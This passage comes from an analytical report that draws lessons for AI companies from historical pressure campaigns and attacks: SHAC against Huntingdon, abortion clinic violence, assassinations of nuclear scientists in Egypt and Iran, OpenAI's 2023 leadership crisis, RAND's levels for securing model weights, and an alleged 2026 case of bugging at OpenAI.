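The exchange never confirmed that activists were the reason, but the timing makes it likely. BioWorld reported that the exchange had accepted the application only 16 days earlier, and that activists had been targeting its employees and associated companies ever since. SHAC had published contact details for all of the exchange's managers and asked supporters to phone or email them, according to Chemistry World. The decision also fits the rule, because one small listing was worth little to the exchange.

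Huntingdon nevertheless survived. A few weeks before the postponement, Cass had pointed to several years of significant growth in revenue and earnings, so customers were still buying its tests. The British government had given it an account at the Bank of England and arranged its insurance when commercial firms would not. The parent company later listed its shares on another exchange in the New York group, and its chief executive eventually bought the business and took it private. The activists drove away much of its finance and made capital harder to raise, but they did not stop the animal testing.

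Britain and the United States both passed laws against this kind of pressure. A British act of 2005 made it a specific crime to use unlawful acts or threats to make someone stop dealing with an animal research organisation. The American Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 extended an earlier law to cover threats against people and businesses connected with such an organisation.

However, the most important convictions did not depend on the new laws. In March 2006 a federal jury in New Jersey convicted six activists and SHAC's American arm under a 1992 law. In 2009 a British court sentenced seven activists to between four and 11 years in prison for blackmail, an offence much older than the campaign. The campaign declined after these cases and closed in 2014, the year British research bodies signed an agreement to be more open about animal research.

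Imprisoning the organisers is the most plausible reason for the decline, because SHAC relied on a small group to choose targets and publish their details. The new laws may have discouraged others from taking over, but they came so close to the prosecutions that the two effects are hard to separate.

### Violence against abortion clinics

The history of American abortion clinics provides better statistical evidence, because attackers struck many places at different times. In *Aftershocks*, the economists Jacobson and Royer (2011) studied more than 300 acts of extreme violence against abortion providers between 1973 and 2003. They left out ordinary protest, which clinics expect and which is harder to measure. Most of the attacks were arsons, bombings and attacks with butyric acid, a foul-smelling chemical, and a few were murders.

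They compared each county before and after its first attack, using changes in other counties over the same years to show what would probably have happened without the attack. Attackers tended to choose populous counties with many abortions, so comparing these directly with counties that had no attacks would be misleading. The method assumes that the timing of attacks was unrelated to other local changes that affected abortion. To check this, they counted newspaper headlines about abortion and found no rise before attacks.

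In the working-paper version of their study, Jacobson and Royer (2010) estimate that an attack on an abortion provider reduced the number of providers per woman of childbearing age in a county by 6–9% and the abortion rate by 8–9%. Attackers concentrated on providers outside hospitals, where the declines were 10–14%. The declines lasted for years.

The declines were no larger where attacks had caused more expensive damage, which suggests that rebuilding after a fire doesn't explain all of them and that some doctors or patients stayed away out of fear. The number of non-hospital providers fell by more than 75% after murders and attempted murders, but the analysis included only three such cases, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

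The number of providers performing 1,000 or more abortions a year hardly changed, whereas the number performing between 400 and 999 fell by about a third. Jacobson and Royer suggest that the largest clinics, which often belonged to national chains, could pay for repairs and guards. Some clinics may have moved between size categories, so the difference by size is less certain than the overall decline.

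Much of the care moved to nearby counties. Abortion rates within 50 miles of an attack rose enough to offset about 65% of the local decline, though the estimate is imprecise and the offset could have been complete. Births provide a separate check because officials record them by where the mother lives, regardless of where she might have gone for an abortion. Births rose by about 1% between seven and 11 months after an attack, then returned to normal. The increase was roughly 5,700 births, equal to between 8% and 13% of the fall in abortions in the year after an attack.

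The attackers therefore changed what individual providers did without greatly reducing the number of abortions. Patients who wanted an abortion badly enough travelled to another clinic. The violence still harmed patients, who had to travel further, and staff, who worked in fear. In a 2005 survey that Jacobson and Royer cite, 23% of facilities reported that at least one member of staff had resigned that year because of violence, harassment or intimidation. *The Utility of Deterrence-Based Sanctions in the Prevention of Violence* (Bartholomew, 2012), a doctoral study of crimes against abortion providers, describes an earlier study of 71 clinic workers in which 21% met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, nearly three times the rate in the general population.

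Jacobson and Royer subtracted national trends, which could be an important limitation because it also removed any fear that an attack spread across the whole country. If a murder in Florida made doctors in Oregon stop performing abortions, their method would miss it. They found no sign that fear spread to neighbouring counties, which makes a large national effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

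### The federal clinic-access law

In May 1994 Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, which made it a federal crime to use force, threats or physical obstruction against people seeking or providing reproductive health care. For *Abortion Clinics* (1998), GAO asked 42 clinics which kinds of incident they had experienced in the two years before the law and in the two years ending in March 1998.

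| Incident | Clinics affected before the law | Clinics affected in 1996–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Blockades | 27 | 6 |
| Vandalism | 36 | 19 |
| Death threats | 31 | 16 |
| Stalking | 25 | 12 |
| Hate mail or harassing calls | 40 | 37 |
| Picketing | 41 | 42 |

Staff at 35 of the clinics credited the law with deterring or reducing incidents. But GAO had chosen clinics with unusually high levels of violence before 1994, and violence at such clinics would tend to fall even without the law. GAO also asked only whether each kind of incident had happened, so a clinic with one death threat counted the same as a clinic with 50.

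National figures also show a fall, but its timing makes the law's role harder to judge. The National Abortion Federation, which represents providers, counted 434 violent incidents in 1993, 160 in 1994 and 110 in 1996, according to *Law enforcement key to violence decline*. About 85% of that fall came between 1993 and 1994, although the law was in force for only the last seven months of 1994. The Feminist Majority Foundation, an advocacy group, instead measured the share of clinics facing severe violence, which fits the law's timing better because it peaked at 51.9% in 1994 and fell to 22.2% by 1998.

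Bartholomew reached the opposite conclusion about the law. Using incidents from 1975 to 2008, he found that both minor and major crimes against providers were more common when the law was in force, which he interpreted as a backlash. An anti-abortion group had similarly told GAO that the law drove away peaceful protesters and caused more extreme violence. But Congress passed the law because violence was rising, and the law applied to every American clinic at once, leaving none for comparison. It is therefore hard to attribute either the fall or the supposed backlash to the law with much confidence.

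The evidence is strongest for blockades. People who block a door do it openly and usually hope to do it again, so the prospect of six months in prison and a $10,000 fine for a first offence is a good reason to stop. Someone prepared to commit murder already risks life in prison, so an additional federal charge is much less likely to deter them.

The effect of a law like this also depends on who enforces it. In 2025 President Donald Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the act, and the Justice Department said it would use the act to protect abortion clinics only in "extraordinary circumstances", according to the National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report*. The federation found that more providers experienced at least one incident that year. In April 2026 the department accused its previous leaders of using the law selectively against anti-abortion activists and fired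 four prosecutors who had worked on such cases, according to CBS News' *Justice Department releases report accusing Biden-era DOJ of uneven enforcement*.

The act remains in force and also covers places of worship. The administration used it to sue pro-Palestinian protesters, but a judge dismissed the case in October 2026 and gave the government 30 days to amend it, according to *US judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit that used abortion clinic access law* (Singh, 2026). If an AI company supported a similar law for its own staff, their protection could change with each administration.

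### How far AI companies resemble these targets

The people threatening AI companies are not coordinated, which weakens their power to change company policy. Suppose ten strangers, each acting alone, together create a 4% chance of an attack that would cost a company $500 million, and each accounts for a tenth of that chance. Satisfying one of them lowers the chance to 3.6%, which reduces the company's expected loss by $2 million. It may also anger another of the ten, for example if the first wants a model withdrawn and the second wants an older model restored. Nobody can promise on behalf of all ten that the threats will stop. A bank under pressure from SHAC, by contrast, was dealing mainly with one campaign.

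However, the clinic cases show that scattered attackers can change behaviour if they all want the same thing. Many of the people who attacked clinics acted alone, but every doctor knew that they wanted abortions to stop. A doctor who gave up the work met all of their demands. An AI researcher who leaves the industry, or becomes impossible to identify, similarly removes herself as a target for most people who are angry about AI, whether they fear extinction or unemployment. No single change in company policy would satisfy so many of them. This is a further reason to expect individuals to withdraw before companies comply.

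Frontier developers also resemble the largest clinics more than the medium-sized ones, because they can pay for guards and repairs. Their wealth makes policy concessions expensive, since delaying a popular model could cost far more than an attack. But it also makes demands for money easier to meet, so an extortionist who wants cash is more likely to succeed than one who wants the company to stop training models.

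If one developer withdrew a model, many of its customers could also switch to a rival within a day, much more easily than a patient could travel to another county. The developer would lose their business, with little effect on the world's supply of AI. Its managers would therefore have good reason to refuse, and an attacker who understood this would see little point in coercing one company. An angry or deluded attacker may not reason this way, so a company could still be attacked even where coercion is unlikely to work.

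AI developers most resemble Huntingdon in their dependence on other businesses. They rely on a few suppliers of chips and computing power, and they also need insurers and landlords. No such business is publicly known to have dropped a frontier developer because of threats. The main computing suppliers would lose some of their largest customers by doing so, which gives them far more to lose than Huntingdon's bank and insurers had.

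Insurers and landlords may be more sensitive to threats, because one client is a smaller part of their business and they have other property and tenants to protect. Bartholomew notes that insurers raised premiums or cancelled policies after attacks on clinics, and that California and Washington passed laws to limit this. An AI company could pay a much higher premium than a clinic, and might own its buildings or insure itself. If no commercial insurer would cover the company, a government that considered it important to national security would probably insure it, as Britain did for Huntingdon, and the company would then depend on that government for its cover.

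## What losing key people does to a technical programme

Violence can change an organisation even if nobody gives in to a demand, because the organisation may lose someone it needs. Jordan and Whitlark's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* counts nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. No state is publicly known to have done this to an AI developer, so the evidence must come from other fields.

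### How one loss can spread

The most direct damage is lost knowledge. An engineer who dies may have been the only person who knew why a design failed, so her colleagues would have to find out again. If she kept good notes, this might take them a week. Losing her can also break up the team, even though the other members still have all their skills, for example if she settled their arguments or persuaded managers to fund the work.

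If the lost person was in charge, colleagues may compete to replace them, and decisions may be delayed until someone gets the job. The new leader may also have different aims. Someone who kills a chief executive to slow down AI cannot choose the successor, who may want to develop it faster.

An organisation can lose more people to fear than to the attack itself. Suppose an attacker kills one engineer in a team of 200, and 5% of the others resign out of fear. The team has then lost 11 people. Candidates who turn down jobs there add to the loss, though they are hard to count.

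Those who stay may try to protect the organisation by hiding staff names, hiring guards and telling colleagues only what they need to know. These measures make further attacks harder, but they also slow work, because engineers can't ask each other for help as freely, and make the organisation harder for outsiders to inspect.

### Unexpected deaths among scientists

The best measurements of how lost knowledge and broken teams affect research come from American medical research. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors had not died. After a death, the collaborators' output, weighted towards papers in frequently cited journals, fell by 5–8%.

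The decline is modest for each person, but the average scientist in the study had 47 collaborators. Together, the collaborators lost about as much output as two to four of them would normally produce, in addition to the loss of the dead scientist's own work.

The decline in collaborators' output became statistically clear only three to four years after the scientist's death, and output did not recover in the years studied. Azoulay and colleagues suggest the delay occurred because collaborators took time to use up the scientist's last ideas and many had grants lasting three to five years. If AI research behaved similarly, a company could lose a leading researcher and see no effect on its next model.

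The loss of the dead scientist's ideas seems to have hurt collaborators more than the loss of the scientist's connections. Output fell by 12.2% among collaborators whose research topics were closest to the scientist's. It fell no further among those at the same institution, or among those whose dead co-author had links to grant committees. The study could not rule out every other kind of influence, such as the scientist speaking to a journal editor on a collaborator's behalf.

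A death can also make room for other people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a later study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined the specialised subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while researchers who had never collaborated with the scientist published 8.6% more. Within five years the newcomers had made up the whole decline, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited. They seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

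The 20.7% figure covers only papers in one subfield, whereas the 5–8% figure covers everything the collaborators published. Some collaborators may therefore have moved to other topics, in which case the subfield lost more than science as a whole did.

These results would probably be different if someone had killed the scientists. A killing can make colleagues fear they are next and give a university reason to hide its staff, while a heart attack does neither. A killer can also choose the worst moment for the project, or attack the obvious successors as well. The studies therefore measure the effects of lost ideas and disrupted collaboration, but not those of colleagues being scared off or institutions tightening security.

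Killers may also choose the wrong target. During the Second World War, American intelligence sent an officer with a pistol to a lecture by the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, with orders to put him out of action if Germany seemed close to an atomic bomb. Heisenberg gave no sign that it was, and he survived. Tobey (2020) points out that the Allied scientists tended to overestimate his part in the German programme, even though several of them had studied with him. An outsider working from a list of famous names would probably know much less than they did about who matters.

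### Egypt's German rocket engineers

Egypt had few rocket specialists of its own, so it used West Germans when it began building long-range rockets in 1960. Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke held senior posts, according to *Egypt Missile Overview*, a history by NTI, an American nuclear-risk organisation. Egypt test-fired four rockets in July 1962. The tests alarmed Israel, and its intelligence service, Mossad, responded with letter bombs, killings and appeals to the West German government, according to *Operation Damocles*, a Publishers Weekly review of a book about the campaign.

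Mossad reportedly killed Heinz Krug, who ran a German company that bought parts for the programme, and tried to kill an electronics expert, Hans Kleinwächter. In early 1963 two men threatened Goercke's daughter to make him give up his work. A Swiss court convicted them. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* describes a scandal that endangered Israel's improving relations with West Germany. Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, then halted the operation.

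About 500 of the Germans were still working in Egypt when Goercke finally left, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There*. If fear had been the main reason for leaving, most of them would probably have left soon after these attacks.

Many of those who left later had been offered better jobs. According to unconfirmed reports in JTA's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay*, West Germany and other Western governments were quietly arranging well-paid work elsewhere, and 120 workers at an aircraft factory, 60% of its staff, had given notice. Mossad's known targets were senior rocket specialists and their suppliers, so pay explains the aircraft workers' departures better than fear does.

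Egypt could replace the German rocket experts who left. According to JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt*, more than 120 German engineers and technicians arrived in the weeks after early December 1964, more than had left. The attacks of the previous two years evidently had not deterred the new arrivals.

The number of Germans fell after West Germany angered Egypt by deciding to establish diplomatic relations with Israel, and at least 80 went home in five months. JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets* attributed the departures to low morale over the quarrel, Egypt's shortage of foreign currency for their salaries, and offers from the German government and industry, but did not mention attacks.

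Threats probably mattered more to the senior men, though they didn't always have the effect Israel wanted. In JTA's *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites*, Pilz said he would not return to West Germany because the authorities had not sufficiently guaranteed his safety. The bombs had therefore given him a reason to stay in Egypt, where the government had tightened security and given the scientists pistols. He later refused to renew his contract and left secretly. JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them* reported that no German then held a senior position in the programme, although Egypt was still looking for replacements.

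The journalist Ronen Bergman, quoted by Jewish Virtual Library, wrote that nearly all the scientists accepted German jobs, "perhaps in fear for their lives". Middle East Quarterly's *Nasser and the Missile Age in the Middle East* (2007) reports that Owen Sirrs, an American intelligence analyst, credited both West German repatriation and Israeli coercion with ending the programme. It is plausible that both influenced Pilz and his senior colleagues, since a frightened man is more likely to accept a good offer. The job offers and unpaid salaries better explain why hundreds of ordinary engineers left, because their departures followed these much more closely than they followed the attacks.

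Even the loss of every senior German may not have decided the outcome. Egypt had planned to build 900 missiles by 1970, but none entered service, because the engineers never worked out how to guide them. Kleinwächter's expertise in electronics might have helped, but there is no evidence that he was close to a solution. Egypt cancelled the programme's funding in 1967, after losing a war with Israel.

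### The killings in Iran

Iran's nuclear programme was much larger than Egypt's rocket programme and relied on Iranian scientists, who could not simply go home to better jobs. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. But according to FDD's *The 9 Iranian Nuclear Scientists Israel Has Eliminated* (2025), an analysis by a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, the country had a secret weapons effort called the Amad Plan, which it scaled back and dispersed in 2003 because it feared discovery. The first confirmed assassination came years later, so the killings cannot have caused that dispersal.

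Bombs killed the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi in January 2010 and the engineer Majid Shahriari that November. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011, and another bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant, in January 2012. In November 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the architect of Iran's nuclear programme. Israel has neither confirmed nor denied involvement in these five deaths, according to Law in Action's *How to Kill Scientists and Get Away with It*.

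In June 2025 Israel killed many more scientists within days and openly took responsibility. The Israeli military named 11, and media reports brought the total to almost 20, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (2025). The attacks also killed many of the scientists' relatives.

Iran continued to enrich uranium despite the earlier killings. Before the June 2025 war it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a bomb. That stockpile is a poor measure of what the killings achieved, because Fakhrizadeh and several of the scientists killed in 2025 were associated with designing the weapon, and a country can have plenty of enriched uranium but too few people who know how to build a bomb with it.

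Diplomacy and sabotage also affected Iran's enrichment. Iran agreed to strict limits in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief, and exceeded them after the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. The sabotage included the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged centrifuges at Natanz around the time of the first killings. It is therefore very hard to tell from the stockpile whether any one death delayed the programme.

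Tobey argues that killing scientists delays a nuclear weapons programme only briefly, because such a programme has hundreds of key people. A country with enough scientists to start one will usually have enough to replace a few. The most useful person also changes, from a physicist early on to an engineer or technician later, so an attacker has to predict whose skills the programme will need next. Jordan and Whitlark similarly conclude that killing scientists may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and could increase a government's desire for the bomb.

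The Institute for Science and International Security argues that the killings of 2025 did much more damage. It accepts that a government can't destroy knowledge completely, but points out that people can forget or lose it. Because Iran feared leaks, probably only a few people knew how the parts of the weapon were meant to work together. That secrecy would have made the programme more vulnerable to losing them.

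The damage to a programme depends partly on how many experts are killed at once. Suppose four scientists each understand the whole design. If one dies, any of the other three can teach a replacement, but if all four die in one night, the replacements must work from documents. Jordan and Whitlark describe the scientists killed in June 2025 as potential successors to Fakhrizadeh, so Israel's attack came closer than the earlier assassinations to removing everyone who could teach a replacement. Documents may also have been lost, because the bombing destroyed weapons facilities that probably contained data and equipment.

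To discourage recruits, Israel also used social media during the war to warn a far larger group of scientists that they, and possibly their families, would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, according to Daily Alert's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the Iran War* (2025). It is unclear how many obeyed. Hecker and Milani note in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that Iran's own government had intimidated and imprisoned nuclear scientists for decades, so someone who wanted to leave may have had reason to fear both governments.

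American estimates of the overall delay to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months, in a leaked early intelligence assessment, to about two years, in a later Pentagon statement. Both were mainly about damage to nuclear sites. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update* (2025) reported that Israel struck the enrichment plant at Natanz and facilities at Isfahan in the same opening attacks that killed scientists. The United States bombed nuclear sites later in the war. Because the programme needs both scientists and laboratories, it may be impossible to separate the delay caused by the killings from the delay caused by the damage to the sites.

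The killings from 2010 to 2020 are a better test of the effect of assassination, because nobody was also bombing Iran's nuclear sites from the air. The programme continued after each one. The Institute's argument makes a longer delay to weapon design plausible after June 2025, but only if Iran had not already taught other people what the dead scientists knew. Israel justified the June 2025 attack by claiming that Iran's weapons work had "accelerated significantly" in the months before. If this is true, the earlier killings had not stopped that work.

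### What happened to the inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks what a country is doing partly by inspecting buildings, but its inspectors also need to know what the key scientists do and to interview them. Tobey warned that killings could make a government refuse to share this information or allow interviews, either because it feared for its scientists or because it wanted an excuse.

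Iran was already making the connection in 2011. Fereydoon Abbasi, an engineer wounded in one of the bombings of November 2010, had become head of the country's atomic energy organisation. In a speech to the IAEA's member states that September, he complained that UN and European sanctions documents had published scientists' names and addresses, and called on the agency to "clear its name". The attack had failed to remove him, and he now had considerable power over how Iran dealt with inspectors. (Israel killed him in June 2025.)

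Days after Fakhrizadeh was killed in 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law that required more enrichment and fewer inspections unless other countries eased sanctions. Iran cut back inspectors' access the following February. The killing probably helped the law pass quickly, but the law's main demand was sanctions relief, so Iran might have restricted access anyway.

Access deteriorated much further in 2025. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by late June because the military attacks had made Iran unsafe for them (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*). Iran formally suspended cooperation in July, after the inspectors had left. In September the two sides agreed on how to resume inspections, and by November inspectors had returned to several sites that the June attacks had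 not hit (Qazinform, *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*).

This recovery did not last. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the United States and Israel again attacked nuclear sites. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to any other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use. Its board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

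Iran's deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, an Arabic news report. This suggests that inspectors lost access mainly because of the bombing and the wider conflict, rather than the killings. Iran has also kept inspectors out of undamaged facilities, so danger at the bombed sites can't be the whole explanation. Iran may be withholding access to gain leverage in negotiations, or to hide something.

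Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities. But the IAEA has been unable to track the enriched uranium since June 2025. The attacks may therefore have delayed a bomb but made it harder for outsiders to tell how close Iran is to one.

### OpenAI's five days without Altman

OpenAI has lost its chief executive once, without violence. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with an outsider, Emmett Shear.

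Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The signers included Murati and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal as a board member. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a mostly new board.

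Nothing suggests that OpenAI needed Altman to keep its technology working. ChatGPT stayed available during the five days he was gone. That is far too short a time to show a decline in research, given how long one took to appear among the medical scientists. But the company nearly lost its staff, more than 90% of whom were prepared, at least on paper, to leave over his removal.

However, loyalty to Altman was only one reason to sign. OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and its collapse would have cost many of them a lot of money. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could threaten to leave without risking unemployment. Some were angry that the board had explained so little, and it must have been awkward to be among the few who had not signed.

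Staff also stood to gain by threatening to leave, because the board could reverse its decision. Resigning after a murder could not bring the chief executive back, and there would be no board decision to protest. Staff might even stay, out of solidarity. Extrapolating from the crisis would therefore probably overestimate how many people would leave after a killing, though the crisis provides no evidence about how many would leave out of fear.

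The lasting effect of Altman's dismissal was a change in who controlled OpenAI. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board. A key person's sudden absence can start a struggle that changes an AI company's oversight, even if its research continues as before.

The crisis also shows the limits of naming a successor in advance. Murati knew the company and could take over at once, but she did not support the decision that had put her in charge. Shear had neither the staff's confidence nor time to earn it. A deputy whom employees trusted would have a much easier start after a death than either of them had, because nobody would be campaigning for the previous chief executive to return.

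OpenAI lost Sutskever in May 2024 and Murati that September but went on to release leading models, which suggests that its technical progress did not depend on either of them. However, both had time to hand over their work, which a murdered researcher would not have.

### What carries over to AI companies

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where a few large teams use very expensive equipment, and frontier AI is such a field. A medical researcher can move into a dead colleague's subject with a grant, but a newcomer to frontier AI would need enormous computing power, so established rivals are more likely to take up the work. They may also know much of it already, since techniques are easy to pass on. In that case, killing one researcher would hurt her company more than it would slow AI development.

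Like a large nuclear programme, an AI company also has many capable people and written records of their work. Its code and model weights survive the death of whoever produced them. It can therefore absorb the loss of a single researcher more easily than a small group of rocket designers could in Egypt, where they had brought much of their expertise with them.

The Egyptian case is more relevant to people leaving. Like the German scientists in Egypt, AI researchers can usually find good work elsewhere, whereas most Iranian scientists could not. A threat against one company might therefore push its staff towards a competitor, with little effect on the total amount of AI research. If the whole industry seemed dangerous, some might leave it, but Egypt's experience suggests that pay would still attract replacements, at least for the less prominent jobs.

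The hardest people to replace may be those who test models for dangerous abilities or protect the weights, since fewer people probably do this work than build models. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers improving its models and ten who know how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If fear drives out five people from each group, the company loses 0.5% of the researchers improving its models and half of its biological testers. It could then release its next model on time but with much weaker testing, so threats meant to make AI safer could make it more dangerous.

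Hardening a company against threats could make losing key people more damaging. If only two people know how a safeguard works, fewer employees can reveal the secret, but nobody could repair the safeguard if the company lost both. Iran's weapons programme may have had this weakness. A company can reduce the risk by training several people in different teams for each critical job, although this gives outsiders more people to bribe or threaten.

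## Coercing or recruiting staff to reach model weights and secrets

An attacker who wants a company's secrets needs an employee who is alive, still has access and will do what the attacker asks. None of the people known to have threatened AI staff since 2025 asked for secrets or help getting them, but thieves and foreign states might.

### How pressure on a person gets past technical security

Passwords, encryption and guarded servers keep out strangers, but some employees need access for the company to use its own models. If one of those employees works for an attacker, these controls won't stop her, because her password and badge are valid. The company may still notice if she copies an unusual amount of data.

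Bribery leaves the employee better off, so she has little reason to report it. In 2025 the Justice Department charged two people with acting for Chinese intelligence, alleging that they helped deliver cash for information and look for recruits in the American military. AI engineers earn far more than service members, so a bribe would have to be larger. But a state that would otherwise spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model could offer an engineer several million and still save money.

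A blackmailer needs a secret that the employee is desperate to keep. A company can weaken the blackmailer's position by promising not to dismiss anyone who reports blackmail.

Threats to relatives abroad are harder to counter, because a company in San Francisco can protect an employee's house but not her parents' house in a country whose police are making the threat. The Christian Science Monitor's *After Khashoggi, US aims to shield dissidents from Saudi threats* describes an American investigation into online harassment of Saudi dissidents in the United States and their relatives. No government is publicly known to have threatened an AI employee's family to obtain model weights.

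A recruiter can also appeal to loyalty by telling an engineer that his home country needs his skills. Much of this recruiting is lawful, since governments and companies often try to hire back talented emigrants. It becomes a security problem if the engineer brings his employer's secrets with him, which he may do without anyone asking.

Kidnapping is the hardest of these methods to keep secret, because colleagues or relatives will soon notice that someone is missing. This may not matter to thieves who need secrecy only until they have copied the weights, because the company can't take back a stolen copy.

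An employee acting under threat may ask for help if she believes the company can protect her and won't punish her. Someone who expects a reward has no such reason to come forward. A confidential way to report threats is therefore useful against blackmail and intimidation, but much less so against bribery.

A threatened employee may also give in where her company never would, because she and her family bear the harm if she refuses.

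### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, each based on the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
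| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same organisations in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND recommended keeping the weights on a few systems, giving fewer people access, and setting up programmes to detect insiders working against the company. It expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

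Insiders appear at level 3, but a state can also recruit or threaten an insider, which gives it legitimate access in addition to its own hackers. A company might be safe from an engineer who steals for money on his own but vulnerable to the same engineer if a government threatened his parents.

The levels also apply to weights and not to know-how, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covered separately in their 2026 report for RAND.

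Developers' public claims about security have been weakest on insiders. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had adopted more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It claimed to meet a standard meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not states that specifically targeted the company. Shortly before the release, Anthropic had changed its policy so that the standard also didn't cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The standard therefore appears to fall short of RAND's level 3 on insider threats.

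Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's security levels directly, recommending levels 2 to 4 depending on what a model could do. Recommending a level does not mean the company has reached it, and outsiders have few ways to check either company's security.

### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

Prosecutors allege that around 28 September 2026 the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan hid an audio recorder behind a television in a meeting room used by executives. Staff found it two days later. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025.

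The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). The 27 October indictment did not add charges of trade-secret theft or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*.

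*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI made the statement within days of the arrest, and it does not cover what people said in the room. Prosecutors say that meetings there often dealt with unpublished research, OpenAI's capabilities and its work with governments. A recording of those meetings could reveal a great deal even to someone without access to the weights.

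By late November, prosecutors had found 540 recordings, dozens of which allegedly captured meetings at OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reported that Alfozan had apparently sorted the files by date and content and uploaded some of them to an online storage service. His phone also held a photograph of what looked like the confidential terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company. If this account is accurate, it is strong evidence that he deliberately recorded meetings over several weeks, but much weaker evidence about whom the recordings were for.

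The alleged contact with Saudi Arabia is the main reason to suspect a foreign government. Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged frequent messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who told him about a new Saudi AI project and urged him to join it. He allegedly agreed, but said he would not leave until his OpenAI shares had vested and were his to keep. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, he earned $385,000 a year and had received shares worth $2.2 million on joining. High pay may therefore have kept him at the company without making him want to stay.

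**These reports describe an attempt to recruit Alfozan to a Saudi project, not coercion. They do not show that the royal or anyone else directed him to record meetings.** In October, prosecutors wrote that his motive might have been to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026).

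Some evidence suggests that Alfozan was particularly interested in Saudi business. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reported that he allegedly opened a folder of documents about the Saudi government. He also allegedly repeatedly asked an internal AI tool about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, adds that he was in touch with the communications minister in August and September.

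But Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and had hosted a round table in San Francisco that the minister attended, so he had an ordinary reason for some of this contact. An engineer who hoped to work in Saudi Arabia might also collect inside information to impress a future employer, without being told to.

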